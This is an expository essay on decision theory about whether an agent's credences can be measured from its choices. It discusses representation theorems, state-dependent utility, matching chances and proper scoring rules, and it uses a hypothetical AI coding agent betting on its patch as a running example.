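Gilboa and Schmeidler call their capacities probabilities, and there is a case for taking them to be the agent's credences. If a player knows much more about urn A than about urn B, credences of 0.5 in red from A and 0.4 in red from B reflect that difference, while a credence of 0.5 for each does not. Some non-additive theories of belief don't depend on betting. Neth mentions Dempster–Shafer functions, which measure how far the evidence supports an event. If there is little evidence either way, an event and its opposite can both have low numbers.

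A capacity can be a belief even though the weights change with the prizes. Offering the cautious agent a large prize if the patch fails surely doesn't make it less confident that the patch will fail. The capacity of failing is 0.01 for both tickets, and only the weight that the rule derives from it changes.

A harder problem is that different beliefs can lead to the same choices. Gilboa illustrates his theory with a capacity on which bets on urn A are worth $5 and bets on urn B are worth nothing, so each colour in urn B has capacity 0. If capacity measures belief, the player has no confidence in red and none in black, but is certain that the ball will be one or the other. It seems more natural to say that the player finds the colours equally likely but refuses to rely on so little evidence, which would lead to the same choices.

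Allais's example also counts against reading a capacity as pure belief. With *r*(*x*) = *x*², a 10 per cent chance of five million has a weight of 1 per cent, but this doesn't show that the person disbelieves the stated chance. If caution lowers the weights when people know the chances, it probably also does so when they don't. A capacity inferred from choices would then reflect both belief and caution. This seems the safer reading unless the observer has separate evidence of how the agent treats risk, such as its choices between gambles with known chances.

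### Bets that leave attitude to risk out

Neth avoids much of this problem by returning to Savage's bets with the same two prizes. An agent with a risk function will still prefer the bet on the more likely event, however cautious it is. For example, the cautious agent may be indifferent between a bet on the patch passing and a bet on 600 of the 1,000 tickets in a raffle. If its credence in each is 0.6 and its risk function is *x*², both bets have a weight of 0.36. The observer can report 0.6 without knowing the risk function, whereas Ramsey's formula would give 0.36 even with the correct utilities.

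Neth's theorem uses six conditions on these bets:

- The agent prefers some outcome to another.
- Its choice of which event to bet on doesn't depend on which better and worse prizes the bets have.
- It can rank all bets with the same two prizes, and the ranking is transitive.
- It never prefers a bet to its better prize for certain, or its worse prize for certain to the bet.
- If two events both exclude a third, adding the third event to both bets never changes which bet it prefers.
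- It meets Savage's condition for dividing the states into small events.

The first five hold if and only if the agent's comparisons of likelihood meet de Finetti's basic conditions for an order. If the sixth also holds, exactly one probability function fits that order.

These conditions leave the agent free to behave badly elsewhere. It can make Allais's choices, and it can have no preference between becoming a doctor and becoming a rock star. It can also make outright mistakes. Neth describes a study by Birnbaum and Navarrete in which people chose between two lotteries:

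| | Chances |
|---|---|
| Lottery 1 | 5% of $12, 5% of $14, 90% of $96 |
| Lottery 2 | 10% of $12, 5% of $90, 85% of $96 |

For any amount of money, the first lottery is at least as likely as the second to pay that much or more. Most people still chose the second. Neth thinks it would be strange to conclude that they had no credences.

Measuring credences this way also avoids Meacham and Weisberg's objection that advice to maximize expected utility would be pointless. Suppose simple bets show that the coding agent finds passing more likely than failing. It is then offered two tickets that each pay 2 for partly passing, but the first pays 1 for passing and the second pays 1 for failing. If the agent prefers the second, the observer can point out the mistake. Neth makes the same point with coloured marbles.

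The theorem rules out Ellsberg's choices because they break the fifth condition. An agent that trusts raffles more than patches might prefer a bet on 500 raffle tickets to a bet that the patch passes, and also prefer a bet on the other 500 to a bet that it doesn't pass. Passing and not passing would then each have a probability below 0.5, but the two probabilities must add up to 1.

The theorem also shares one of Savage's restrictions, since it shows only that exactly one *probability* function fits the order. It therefore doesn't rule out an observer who takes square roots and says that the agent has credence 0.775 both in passing and in winning with 600 raffle tickets. But it does count against the fifth observer. If the agent's credences are additive and cover both the raffle and the patch, a credence of 0.7 in passing would make the agent prefer the bet on passing to a bet on 600 tickets.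 The raffle therefore separates confidence from attitude to risk if the agent has additive credences and treats both kinds of bet alike.

### Agents with disorderly credences

Neth allows strange preferences as long as the agent's comparisons of likelihood are coherent. Elliott (2017), in *A Representation Theorem for Frequently Irrational Agents*, allows the credences to be incoherent too. He thinks capacities are only slightly more realistic than probabilities, because they require an agent to be at least as confident in anything an event implies as in the event itself, and people don't always notice what an event implies.

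Elliott uses Ramsey's method, but only on gambles with at most two outcomes, one if a proposition is true and the other if it is false. If an agent's preferences satisfy his axioms, they determine a unique credence function and utilities on an interval scale. The agent's credences in a proposition and its negation must add up to 1, but the axioms put almost no constraint on how those two relate to its other credences. In one of his examples, an agent has credence 0.75 in *P* and 0.25 in "*P* or *Q*". A coding agent like this could be 75 per cent confident that its patch will pass and 25 per cent confident that it will either pass or partly pass.

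The axiom Elliott finds least plausible requires every gamble on the same proposition to imply the same credence, whatever the prizes. He shows that the observer can drop this axiom and report a range of credences instead. If one gamble on *P* implies a credence of 1/2 and another implies 1/4, the range is from 1/4 to 1/2. A third gamble that implies 1/3 doesn't change the range, while one that implies 1/5 widens it. The agent might have a precise credence inside the range and value gambles inconsistently, or it might have no precise credence, so Elliott doesn't claim that the range is the agent's credence.

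To get this flexibility, Elliott assumes the agent is neutral about risk when it considers these gambles. If it isn't, he says, the observer should ask what it would prefer if it were. Caution distorts even Ramsey's method of measuring utility. With the risk function *x*², an event with credence 1/2 has a weight of only 1/4 when it brings the better prize. So when Ramsey would infer from an indifference that two steps in utility are equal, one can be three times as large as the other.

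Even if the observer knows the utilities, the cautious agent's range is wide. The agent values a gamble with utility 10 if the patch passes and 0 otherwise at 3.6, which implies a credence of 0.36 in passing. If the prizes are swapped, it values the gamble at 1.6, which implies a credence of 0.16 in not passing and so 0.84 in passing. The range from 0.36 to 0.84 includes the 0.6 that Neth's method finds, but the observer can't tell from it whether the agent is cautious, inconsistent or vague.

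### How erratic can an AI system be?

Neither theorem would help much with a system that sometimes chooses differently when an offer is repeated. Both allow an agent to be irrational, but they assume that its irrationality is stable and that it has a preference to find. If the coding agent takes the bet on passing in six trials out of ten and the raffle in the other four, the observer could treat the majority choice as its preference, but that is a further assumption that the theorems don't justify.

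The wording of an offer can cause a similar problem. Elliott discusses a doctor deciding whether to give 1,000 patients a treatment that will cure 75 per cent of them and kill the rest. The doctor's choice seems to depend on whether the result is described as 750 lives saved or 250 deaths. Elliott suggests that the description may affect which part of the outcome the doctor thinks about. His axioms apply to the options as the agent understands them, so they could still hold. But an observer of a language model knows only how the offer was worded, and might mistake a difference in how the model understands two wordings for an inconsistency in its credences.

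Some failures are easy to test for. Neth's second condition fails if an agent would rather bet one dollar on passing than on failing, but would rather bet two dollars on failing than on passing. An observer who finds such reversals has no stable ranking of which outcome the agent thinks is more likely. Elliott's method might still give a range, but the observer must first decide which propositions the agent has credences in, because preferences don't determine that.

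The weakest of Neth's six conditions is that the agent prefers some outcome to another, but it may be the hardest to check in a language model. Neth repeats an example from Eriksson and Hájek of a Zen monk who has credences but is indifferent between all outcomes, so no bet could reveal what the monk believes. Similarly, if a language model is indifferent between the prizes, its choices among tickets may look orderly without revealing anything about its confidence.

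## Can choices separate how likely a state is from how much it matters?

The sixth observer could attribute to the coding agent a credence of one third in each state because the expected utility rule multiplies each state's probability by the utility of the outcome there, and only the product affects choice. If the probability halves and the utility doubles, the product stays the same.

Another observer could report credences of 0.3 in passing, 0.3 in partly passing and 0.4 in failing. On this description, every prize has twice its usual utility if the patch passes, its usual utility if the patch partly passes, and a quarter of its usual utility if the patch fails. The three tickets are worth exactly what they were worth before:

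| Act | Patch passes (0.3) | Partly passes (0.3) | Fails (0.4) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *f* | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| *g* | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0.6 |
| *h* | 0 | 0 | 1.25 | 0.5 |

A utility that varies with the state like this is state-dependent. The observer can make as many such rivals as they like. Take any probability function *q* that gives some probability to every state the original function *p* does, and multiply the utilities in each state by *p*(*s*)/*q*(*s*). Then

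*q*(*s*) · [*p*(*s*)/*q*(*s*)] · *u*(*f*(*s*)) = *p*(*s*) · *u*(*f*(*s*)),

so every act keeps its expected utility.

Unlike the order-preserving relabellings, these rival descriptions can change which states are more likely than others. Failing was the least likely state and is now the most likely. Credences of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, with multipliers of 6, 1 and 1/6, would reverse the order of the three states. *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* points out that events with equal probabilities on one description can have unequal probabilities on the other.

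The difference matters to a user deciding whether to release the patch. If the rival description is right, the agent thinks failure is the most likely result, but bets as if it were confident of success because it cares little about prizes after a failure.

The raffle helped to separate confidence from caution, but it can't separate how likely a state is from how much it matters. Suppose the agent is indifferent between a prize of utility 1 if the patch passes and the same prize if the winning raffle ticket is among 600 of the 1,000 sold. On the rival description, passing has probability 0.3 and doubles the prize's utility, so the first bet is worth 0.6. The raffle bet wins with probability 0.6 whether or not the patch passes, and its prize has an average utility of 0.3 × 2 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 1, so it is also worth 0.6. The agent would therefore be indifferent on this description too,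 although its credence in passing is only 0.3.

Ramsey's method has the same weakness. *H* could pass his test for an event that the agent considers as likely as not, even if the agent's credence in *H* is 1/3, if prizes are worth twice as much to the agent when *H* occurs. Ramsey meant to exclude such cases by requiring that the agent not care about *H* for its own sake. Baccelli (2019), in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, objects that this assumes prizes are worth the same to the agent whether or not *H* occurs, which the agent's choices can't show.

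### Mr Smith's bets

The economist Robert Aumann raised the problem in a letter to Savage, using the example of a man whose wife needs a dangerous operation. Baccelli (2015), in *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, develops the example. Mr Smith is a surgeon, and his wife wants his opinion of her chances before she decides whether to have the operation. A decision theorist tries to find out what he thinks by offering him bets. If she survives, $*x* has utility *x* for him. If she dies, its utility depends on how he reacts:

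| Reaction to her death | Utility of $*x* if she dies | His credence that she will die | What his bets suggest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Becomes more cautious | √*x* | 1/2 | Depends on the stakes |
| Gives up worldly things | −*x* | 1/3 | Less likely than an impossible event |
| Stops caring about anything | The same for every *x* | 1/2 | Probability 0 |
| Enjoys everything half as much | *x*/2 | 1/2 | Probability 1/3 |

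The theorist can detect the first two reactions because they break Savage's conditions. Suppose the cautious husband can bet on his wife's death or on an event with probability 1/10 that can occur only if she lives. If the prize is $100, the bet on her death is worth 0.5 × √100 = 5 and the other is worth 0.1 × 100 = 10. If the prize is $9, they are worth 1.5 and 0.9. So he seems to change his mind about which event is more likely when the prize changes. The ascetic husband would rather have a bet he can't win than a bet on her death, because he wouldn't want the money if she died.

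The other two reactions break none of Savage's conditions. In both cases the husband thinks his wife's chances are even, but a theorist who follows Savage will conclude that the devastated husband is certain she will live and that the downhearted one thinks she is twice as likely to live as to die. Mrs Smith could then agree to the operation because of confidence her husband doesn't have.

Baccelli concludes that bets like these support only one safe inference about credence. If the agent cares which prize it receives when an event occurs, it must give that event a probability above zero, but the bets don't show how high that probability is.

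These cases are ordinary. Insurance economists commonly assume that the utility of money depends on a person's health. This assumption becomes a problem only when someone tries to infer the person's beliefs from the policies that person buys.

### One bet in two currencies

Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane argued in 1990 that an agent's fair betting odds need not be its degrees of belief. In Baccelli's version of their currency example, an agent bets on an event *E* that will also affect the exchange rate between dollars and euros. A euro will be worth one dollar if *E* occurs and two dollars if it doesn't.

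If the agent is indifferent between winning $1 on *E* and winning $1 on its opposite, its dollar bets imply a probability of 1/2 for *E*. But €1 is worth $2 if *E* is false, so the agent finds €1 on the opposite of *E* exactly as good as €2 on *E*, and its euro bets imply a probability of 1/3 for *E*. Both sets of bets come from one orderly set of preferences, and both probabilities obey the usual laws of probability. No trader can exploit the difference, because the exchange rate in each state accounts for it exactly.

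An observer who works in dollars assumes that a dollar is worth the same to the agent in both states, and an observer who works in euros assumes the same about a euro. These assumptions can't both be true, and both may be false, because the agent may care about what the money will buy, and prices in both currencies could differ between the states.

Karni (1996), in *Probabilities and Beliefs*, argues that defining probability in terms of choice relies on a tacit convention that utility is the same in every state, which the axioms don't imply. According to *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making*, we therefore can't test whether the probabilities in Savage's model are the agent's beliefs, even if the agent has numerical beliefs and makes perfectly orderly choices.

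Baccelli accepts that the choice of description doesn't matter to an observer who wants only to predict behaviour, if all the descriptions predict the same choices. Such an observer could record the products of probability and utility and never separate them. But Mrs Smith wants to know what her husband believes, and a user might consult a coding agent to learn what it believes.

### Are prizes worth the same to an AI system in every state?

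An observer who uses the same utilities in all three states is making a claim about what the coding agent wants, and that claim could be false. Suppose developers trained the agent by rewarding it when its code passed tests, and this gave it something like preferences. It might then value a passing patch, which could affect how much it values the prizes on the tickets.

Being pleased when a patch passes wouldn't change how an agent ranks the tickets. If passing adds 100 to the utility of every outcome in that state, it adds 0.6 × 100 = 60 to the expected utility of every ticket, and the ranking stays the same. But the agent's bets could misrepresent its confidence if passing changes how much *difference* a prize makes. An agent that had learned to treat a failed task as finished, with nothing afterwards worth having, would bet like the devastated husband, refusing every bet on failure however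 likely it thought failure was.

Choices among tickets on the patch can't show whether training has such effects on a particular system; that takes other evidence. Using points instead of money doesn't avoid the problem, because points could also matter more in one state than in another.

### Comparing prizes across states

Savage replied that the outcomes in Mr Smith's case were misdescribed. They should be "$50 and she has survived" and "$50 and she has died", each of which can have one fixed utility. But Savage's theorem requires acts that yield any outcome in any state, so some act would have to yield "$50 and she has survived" even in the state where she dies. Baccelli adds that Savage's reply rules out state-dependent utility in advance, even though an agent might have it.

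The economists Edi Karni and David Schmeidler also use these combined outcomes, but they ask the agent for a second ranking, over lotteries with stated chances whose prizes are pairs of a state and an outcome. Because the chances are stated, the agent's own credences don't affect this ranking, so it reveals only the agent's utilities.

The observer could describe two hypothetical lotteries in which the patch is equally likely to pass or fail. The first gives the agent a prize of 1 only if the patch passes, and the second gives it a prize of *k* only if the patch fails. If prizes are worth the same in every state, the agent is indifferent when *k* is 1. With multipliers of 2 for passing and 0.25 for failing, it is indifferent when 2 × 1 = 0.25 × *k*, so *k* is 8. The agent's real bets show that passing has six times the weight of failing. If a prize matters eight times as much after passing,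 the ratio of the agent's credence in passing to its credence in failing is 6/8, the same as 0.3 to 0.4.

*An expected utility theory for state-dependent preferences* (2016) states the conditions for the general result. Both rankings must meet the standard axioms for choice among lotteries, and they must agree within each state. These conditions yield a probability function and utilities that can vary between states. The observer then finds out whether utilities are equal across states rather than assuming that they are.

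Karni and Mongin (2000) note in *On the Determination of Subjective Probability by Choices* that Karni and Schmeidler's probabilities may differ from those given by the classical method, even when an agent's ordinary preferences look the same in every state. For example, the downhearted husband's bets give a probability of 1/3, but the second ranking would correct it to 1/2.

The drawback is that choices alone can't reveal the second ranking. The question about *k* could be read as a counterfactual question about which lottery the agent would choose if it thought passing and failing equally likely. But Karni and Mongin explain that a method that relies on one such set of chances doesn't guarantee a unique answer, because the observer picks the chances arbitrarily. To give a unique answer, the method must also have the agent compare lotteries with different chances, including "the patch certainly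 passes and I get nothing" and "the patch certainly fails and I get the prize". Baccelli describes these as impossible choices. An agent acts on one set of beliefs at a time, so it can never choose between options it holds under different sets.

Karni (2003), in *On the Representation of Beliefs by Probabilities*, therefore calls such preferences introspective. Baccelli (2015) argued that every complete solution must go beyond choices in a similar way, at least when the agent can't influence the events. Even the second ranking doesn't fully solve the case of the devastated husband. It would show that he doesn't care about money if his wife dies, and so that his bets don't reveal how likely he thinks she is to survive, but it wouldn't show what he thinks that probability is.

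### When the weights change with the ticket

An agent that can edit its patch might break it to win a bet on failure, but the economist Jacques Drèze found in 1961 that this kind of influence can also help to identify credences. Suppose the agent can work on the patch after taking a ticket, at no cost to itself, and always works in the way that suits its ticket best. Three ways of working might give these probabilities:

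| Way of working | Passes | Partly passes | Fails | Total after dividing by 2, 1 and 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the patch alone | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Corrects it | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Damages it | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 2.4 |

An observer who multiplies the utilities by 2, 1 and 0.25 has to divide the probabilities by the same numbers to preserve the agent's choices. This gives valid probabilities in the first row (0.3, 0.3 and 0.4), but in the other rows the results don't add up to 1. Baccelli proves more generally that if the agent uses as many sets of probabilities as there are states, and none of them is a weighted combination of the others, then only multipliers of 1 work in every row. The observer can then tell from the choices that utility is the same in every state.

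Karni (2007), in *Bayesian Decision Theory And The Representation Of Beliefs*, also defines probabilities for effects that depend on what the agent does, and argues that Savage's theory can't produce an equivalent result. This remedy suits a coding agent better than Mr Smith, who can't affect the operation. But an observer who uses it has to know something about what the agent can influence. Baccelli (2019), in *Moral Hazard, the Savage Framework, and State-Dependent Utility*, argues that an agent can influence the events it bets on and still make choices that fit Savage's framework, so a good fit doesn't show whether the agent has any influence.

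Most theorists thought influence was the only way to identify credences from choices alone. Baccelli disputed this in a 2019 reappraisal. The proof requires weights that vary from ticket to ticket, for any reason. Under Choquet's rule, they vary with the order of the prizes. Dividing the cautious agent's weights by 2, 1 and 0.25 gives a total of 1.39 for the ticket that pays 5, 2 and 1, and 0.61 for the ticket that pays 1, 2 and 5. The rival description therefore fails for this agent too.

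All of this assumes that a prize's utility can depend on the state but not on the ticket. If it could depend on both, the observer could choose different multipliers for each ticket and the problem would return. Baccelli finds it hard to say what such a utility would mean, which makes the assumption reasonable, but choices don't establish it. The method also doesn't help with an agent that follows expected utility and has no influence over the patch, because its weights never vary. The weights of the agents it does help with may mix belief with caution, so even a unique capacity wouldn't show how confident those agents are.

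### Ranking propositions instead of acts

In Richard Jeffrey's version of decision theory, an agent ranks propositions (claims that could be true) by how much it would welcome learning that they are true. "The patch passes" and "I release the patch" can both appear in the same ranking. The theory has no prizes separate from the states, so the observer need not assume that a prize has the same value in each state, but it has an ambiguity of its own. Bradley (2015), in *Decision Theory with a Human Face*, bases his own account of rational agents on Jeffrey's theory and on the representation theorems that Ethan Bolker and James Joyce proved for it.

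The value of a proposition, *V*, is the average value of the ways it could be true, weighted by their probabilities. For two propositions that exclude each other,

*V*(*X* or *Y*) = [*P*(*X*)*V*(*X*) + *P*(*Y*)*V*(*Y*)] / [*P*(*X*) + *P*(*Y*)].

Given one pair of functions that fits the agent's ranking, the following pair fits it as well:

new *P*(*X*) = *P*(*X*) · (*cV*(*X*) + *d*)

new *V*(*X*) = (*aV*(*X*) + *b*) / (*cV*(*X*) + *d*)

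The four constants must meet three conditions. First, *cV*(*X*) + *d* must be positive for every proposition with positive probability, so that its new probability is also positive. Second, this expression must equal 1 for the certain proposition, so that its probability stays 1. Third, *ad* − *bc* must be positive, so that better propositions still have higher values.

The new pair works because probability times value is additive. If *X* and *Y* exclude each other, *P*·*V* for "*X* or *Y*" is the sum of *P*·*V* for each. The new probability is *c* times *P*·*V* plus *d* times the old probability. The new probability times the new value is *a* times *P*·*V* plus *b* times the old probability. Both are therefore additive, so the new value of "*X* or *Y*" is the average of the new values of *X* and *Y*, weighted by their new probabilities.

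For example, suppose *X* and its opposite each have probability 0.5, and *X* has value 0.5 while its opposite has value −0.5. The certain proposition then has value 0. If *a*, *c* and *d* are 1 and *b* is 0, the new probability of *X* is 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75 and its new value is 0.5/1.5 = 1/3. Its opposite has probability 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and value −0.5/0.5 = −1. The certain proposition still has value 0.75 × 1/3 − 0.25 × 1 = 0, and the order of the three is unchanged. An agent that gives *X* a probability of 0.5 could therefore have the same preferences as one that gives it 0.75.

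The same thing can happen with the patch. Let the values of passing, partly passing and failing be 0.5, −0.5 and −1.5, which also gives the certain proposition the value 0. With *a* and *d* equal to 1 and *b* equal to 0, changing *c* produces these descriptions:

| *c* | Probabilities of passing, partly passing, failing | Values |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.5, −0.5, −1.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.75, 0.225, 0.025 | 0.4, −0.67, −6 |
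| −1 | 0.3, 0.45, 0.25 | 1, −0.33, −0.6 |

In the last row, partly passing is more likely than passing, so this transformation can also change the order of confidence. But it is much more limited than state-dependent utility. The first condition keeps *c* between −2 and 2/3, so the credence in passing must be below 0.8. And once the observer knows the credence in passing, they can work out the other two.

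Bolker proved that these are the only rivals when the agent's preferences meet his conditions, which require that propositions can be divided without end. The patch can turn out in only three ways, so other probabilities also fit the ranking.

The transformation can't change the probabilities if the agent's values have neither an upper nor a lower limit. Some proposition would then be bad enough to make *cV*(*X*) + *d* negative if *c* were positive, or good enough to make it negative if *c* were negative, which isn't allowed. So *c* must be 0 and *d* must be 1, and only the zero and unit of value can still vary. If values have a limit in just one direction, *c* can still vary on one side of zero. An observer with a finite list of propositions will never see unlimited values, so would have to assume that the agent has them.

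Joyce's remedy, in *The Foundations of Causal Decision Theory* (1999), adds a second ranking, which orders propositions by how confident the agent is in them. If each ranking meets his conditions and the two fit together, exactly one probability function both represents the agent's confidence and accounts for its preferences.

In the patch example, even a rough comparison of confidence narrows the range. If the agent is more confident that the patch will pass than that it won't, *c* must be above −1/3, and the credence in passing is between 0.5 and 0.8. An exact comparison fixes both numbers. Suppose the agent doesn't care which ticket wins a raffle. Propositions about the raffle then have the same value as the certain proposition, so their probabilities are the same in every row of the table. If the agent is exactly as confident that the patch will pass as that the winning ticket will be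 one of 600 given tickets out of 1,000, its credence in passing is 0.6 and *c* is 0.

The earlier bet on 600 tickets could not show how confident the agent was, because its choice also depended on how much it wanted the prize in each state. Joyce asks directly which proposition the agent is more confident in. He treats the answer as a separate fact about belief, which the observer can't learn by collecting more preferences of the kind Jeffrey's theory already uses.

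## What would fix the scale?

An observer needs a cardinal anchor to choose among the accounts that put the coding agent's credence in passing at 0.6, 0.7 or one third. A cardinal anchor is a fact or assumption that fixes differences or ratios of confidence as well as their order. Possible anchors are known chances, prizes known to be worth the same in every state, a convention for writing credences, and evidence of confidence from sources other than choice. They rule out different rival accounts, and none rules out all the rivals without further assumptions.

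### Agreeing on how to write credences

The easiest way to fix the scale is by convention. If everyone agrees that credences add over mutually exclusive events and that the certain event has credence 1, the observers who reported 6, 6.4 and 3.98 will convert their numbers to 0.6. They already agreed with the first observer about the agent, so they don't have to give up any claim about it.

The convention doesn't determine the agent's credences by itself, since 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 add up to 1, and so do three credences of one third. It also can't rule out an observer who says that the agent has credence 0.775 in passing and the risk function *x*², even though that observer gives "does not pass" a credence of 0.632 and the two add up to more than 1. The observer is claiming that the agent is cautious, not proposing another way to write 0.6. That claim has consequences for gambles that nobody has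 offered the agent yet, so a decision about notation can't refute it.

The convention also depends on facts about the agent. *The Qualitative Grounds of Quantitative Confidence* describes an agent that multiplies credences by utilities and adds the results, but has credence 1 in an event, −1 in its opposite and 0 in the certain event. If a prize has utility 1 and nothing has utility 0, winning the prize only if the event occurs is worth 1, while winning it whatever happens is worth 1 − 1 = 0. So the agent would rather have the prize in some states than in all of them. Changing the sign of its credences would still leave one negative, and no change of unit can turn a credence of 0 in the certain event into 1. The observers can use the ordinary scale for the coding agent only because its preferences aren't like this.

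### Finding the matching chance

The 1,000-ticket raffle lets the observer offer the agent a prize at a known chance. The agent's matching chance for an event is the known chance at which it is indifferent between the raffle and a bet on the event with the same prize. If the agent is indifferent between 600 raffle tickets and a bet on the patch passing, its matching chance for passing is 0.6.

Suppose two agents make the same choices among all tickets on the patch. One has credence 0.6 that the patch will pass and is neutral about risk. The other has credence 0.775 and the risk function *x*², so it gives passing a weight of 0.775², or about 0.6. The neutral agent values the bet on passing the same as 600 raffle tickets. The cautious agent also gives a known chance *m* a weight of *m*², so it values the bet the same as about 775 raffle tickets. If they are offered either 700 raffle tickets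 or the bet, the neutral agent will take the raffle tickets and the cautious agent will take the bet. An agent with credence 0.7 and a risk function that turns 0.7 into 0.6 would be indifferent between the two.

The same test helps with the more cautious agent whose capacity for passing was 0.36. Three descriptions fit its choices among tickets on the patch, with credences of 0.36, 0.6 and 0.775, and each predicts a matching chance equal to its credence. A user can therefore tell which description is right, if two assumptions hold.

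The first assumption is that credence follows known chance. If the agent knows that it holds 600 of the 1,000 tickets, its credence in winning should be 0.6. The philosopher David Lewis popularized a principle of this kind, which he called the Principal Principle. The second assumption is that the same risk function applies to both patches and raffles.

An observer could reject either assumption. Suppose the agent's matching chance for the patch passing is 0.6, but the observer wants to report a credence of 0.775 with the risk function *x*². They could say that the agent's credence in winning the raffle with 600 tickets is also 0.775. If they treat every known chance and every agent this way, they have only changed the notation, and the convention that credences equal known chances rules this out. Or they could say that the agent is cautious about patches and neutral about raffles, so that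 a credence of 0.775 in the patch and a chance of 0.6 in the raffle both have a weight of 0.6. This is a claim about the agent, and the matching chance can't rule it out.

Neth leans towards a comparativist reading of numbers like these. On that reading, "0.6" means only that the agent is exactly as confident in the patch passing as in winning with 600 of the 1,000 tickets, and there is no further quantity for the observer to find.

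### When known and unknown chances carry different weights

People often seem to break the assumption of a single risk function. Ellsberg's players preferred bets on the urn whose contents they knew. A player might value a bet on red from the unknown urn the same as a known 0.4 chance of winning, and value a bet on black the same way, even though one of the two must be drawn. The player's credences may not add up to 1, or the player may give less weight to a chance that comes from an unfamiliar source.

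Source-dependent weighting describes the second possibility by giving each source of uncertainty its own risk function. The matching chance *m* for the patch then satisfies

*r*_raffle(*m*) = *r*_patch(credence in passing).

The credence and the matching chance are equal for every event only if the two functions are the same. Here are five possible agents:

| Credence in passing | Risk function for patches | Risk function for raffles | Matching chance |
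|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | *x* | *x* | 0.6 |
| 0.6 | *x*² | *x*² | 0.6 |
| 0.6 | *x*² | *x* | 0.36 |
| 0.775 | *x*² | *x* | 0.6 |
| 0.36 | *x* | *x*² | 0.6 |

Four of them match passing at 0.6, with credences that range from 0.36 to 0.775.

People don't always prefer the known chance. *Belief Elicitation When More Than Money Matters Controlling for Control* discusses someone who is 60 per cent sure of placing in the top half on a task, but would still rather bet on that than take a known 70 per cent chance of the same prize. Their matching chance is above 70 per cent because they like betting on themselves. The psychologists Chip Heath and Amos Tversky thought such preferences might make it impossible to derive beliefs from bets. The paper gives more reason for hope, because its first experiment elicits people's beliefs about themselves with two different mechanisms and compares the results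 to isolate the desire for control and measure the bias it causes. A coding agent that bets on its own patch is in a similar position, so if it has anything like that desire, the bias could affect its matching chance too.

An observer can detect some of these effects by also finding the matching chance for the opposite event and checking whether the two chances add up to 1. For the unknown urn they add up to 0.8, which is a clear warning. But the check can miss errors. A person whose credences are 0.6 for success and 0.4 for failure, but who likes betting on their own success, might have matching chances of 0.7 and 0.3, which add up to 1 even though both are wrong.

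### Prizes worth the same in every state

Matching chances don't help with state-dependent utility, because the agent with credence 0.3 in passing also matches passing with a 0.6 chance. Raising the stakes or using a finer raffle won't change this.

To see what the observer is missing, let *c* be the agent's credence in an event, and let *k* be how many times as much the prize matters if the event occurs as it does, on average, if it doesn't. For an agent that maximizes expected utility,

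*m* / (1 − *m*) = *k* · *c* / (1 − *c*).

In the example, the prize has a multiplier of 2 if the patch passes and an average multiplier of 0.4/0.7, or about 0.57, if it doesn't, so *k*, the ratio of the two, is 3.5. The agent's credence of 0.3 gives odds of 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43. Multiplying these odds by *k* gives 1.5, which corresponds to a matching chance of 0.6. If *k* is 1, the matching chance equals the credence.

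Such cases are easy to construct with money. Imagine a human programmer with Bernoulli's logarithmic utilities who will have £2,000 if a patch passes and £1,000 if it doesn't. A small prize is worth half as much to the programmer in the richer state, so *k* is ½. If the programmer's credence in passing is 0.6, the odds fall from 1.5 to 0.75, and the matching chance is about 0.43. The programmer therefore bets as if the patch will probably fail, despite thinking it will probably pass. An observer who knows about the bonus and the shape of the programmer's utility can correct the distortion, but no one can detect it from the matching chance alone.

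An agent with multipliers of 2, 1 and 0.25 still prefers a larger prize in every state, so checking for that preference isn't enough to detect such a distortion.

Experimenters usually deal with the problem by choosing events that nobody has a stake in, such as the colour of a ball. It's reasonable to assume that $8 is worth the same to a student whichever ball comes out. If the observer knows that the coding agent's prizes are also worth the same to it whatever happens, the observer can rule out the accounts with credences of 0.3 and one third, but not those with credences of 0.7 and 0.775, which don't assume that the prizes vary in worth.

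### Paying for an honest number

Finding a matching chance takes many choices. Economists who want to know what people believe often ask for a number instead, and tie the payment to the answer so that an honest report is the best one. A payment scheme with this property is a proper scoring rule. The most common is the quadratic rule. If the agent reports *q* as the probability that the patch will pass, it might receive

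£[1 − (1 − *q*)²] if the patch passes, and £[1 − *q*²] if it doesn't.

An agent with credence *c* that reports *q* expects an average payment of 1 − *c*(1 − *c*) − (*q* − *c*)². Only the last term depends on the report, and it is zero when *q* equals *c*. For example, an agent with credence 0.6 that reports 0.6 gets 84 pence if the patch passes and 64 pence if it doesn't, so it expects 76 pence on average. If it reports 0.5, it gets 75 pence either way.

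This argument assumes that the agent cares only about the average payment. Offerman, Sonnemans and colleagues stress in *A Truth Serum for Non-Bayesians* (2009) that scoring rules, as traditionally used, are valid only on that assumption. If the agent's utility is the square root of the money it receives, it will report about 0.58 when its credence is 0.6, and about 0.74 when its credence is 0.8.

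A risk function can distort the report more. An agent with credence 0.6 in passing, additive credences, the risk function *x*² and utility proportional to money will report exactly ½, which guarantees 75 pence. If it reports more than ½, passing brings the larger payment and gets a weight of only 0.6² = 0.36, so the agent wants to lower its report. If it reports less than ½, not passing brings the larger payment and gets a weight of 0.4² = 0.16, which leaves 0.84 for passing, so the agent wants to raise its report. The same agent would report ½ at any credence between about 0.29 and 0.71, so an observer learns very little from the report.

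*The Binarized Scoring Rule* (Hossain and Okui, 2013) avoids the problem of curved utility by rewarding the agent with a chance of winning a prize. In the quadratic version, a computer draws a random number between 0 and 1, and the agent wins if the square of its error is smaller than that number. An agent that reports *q* therefore has a 1 − (1 − *q*)² chance of winning if the patch passes and a 1 − *q*² chance if it doesn't. Because the agent either wins the prize or doesn't, the shape of its utility makes no difference, and any agent that wants the highest overall chance of winning will report its credence. This includes an agent with a risk function, as long as it combines the two chances into an overall chance before applying that function. If it treats the two chances like two sums of money, it will go back to reporting ½.

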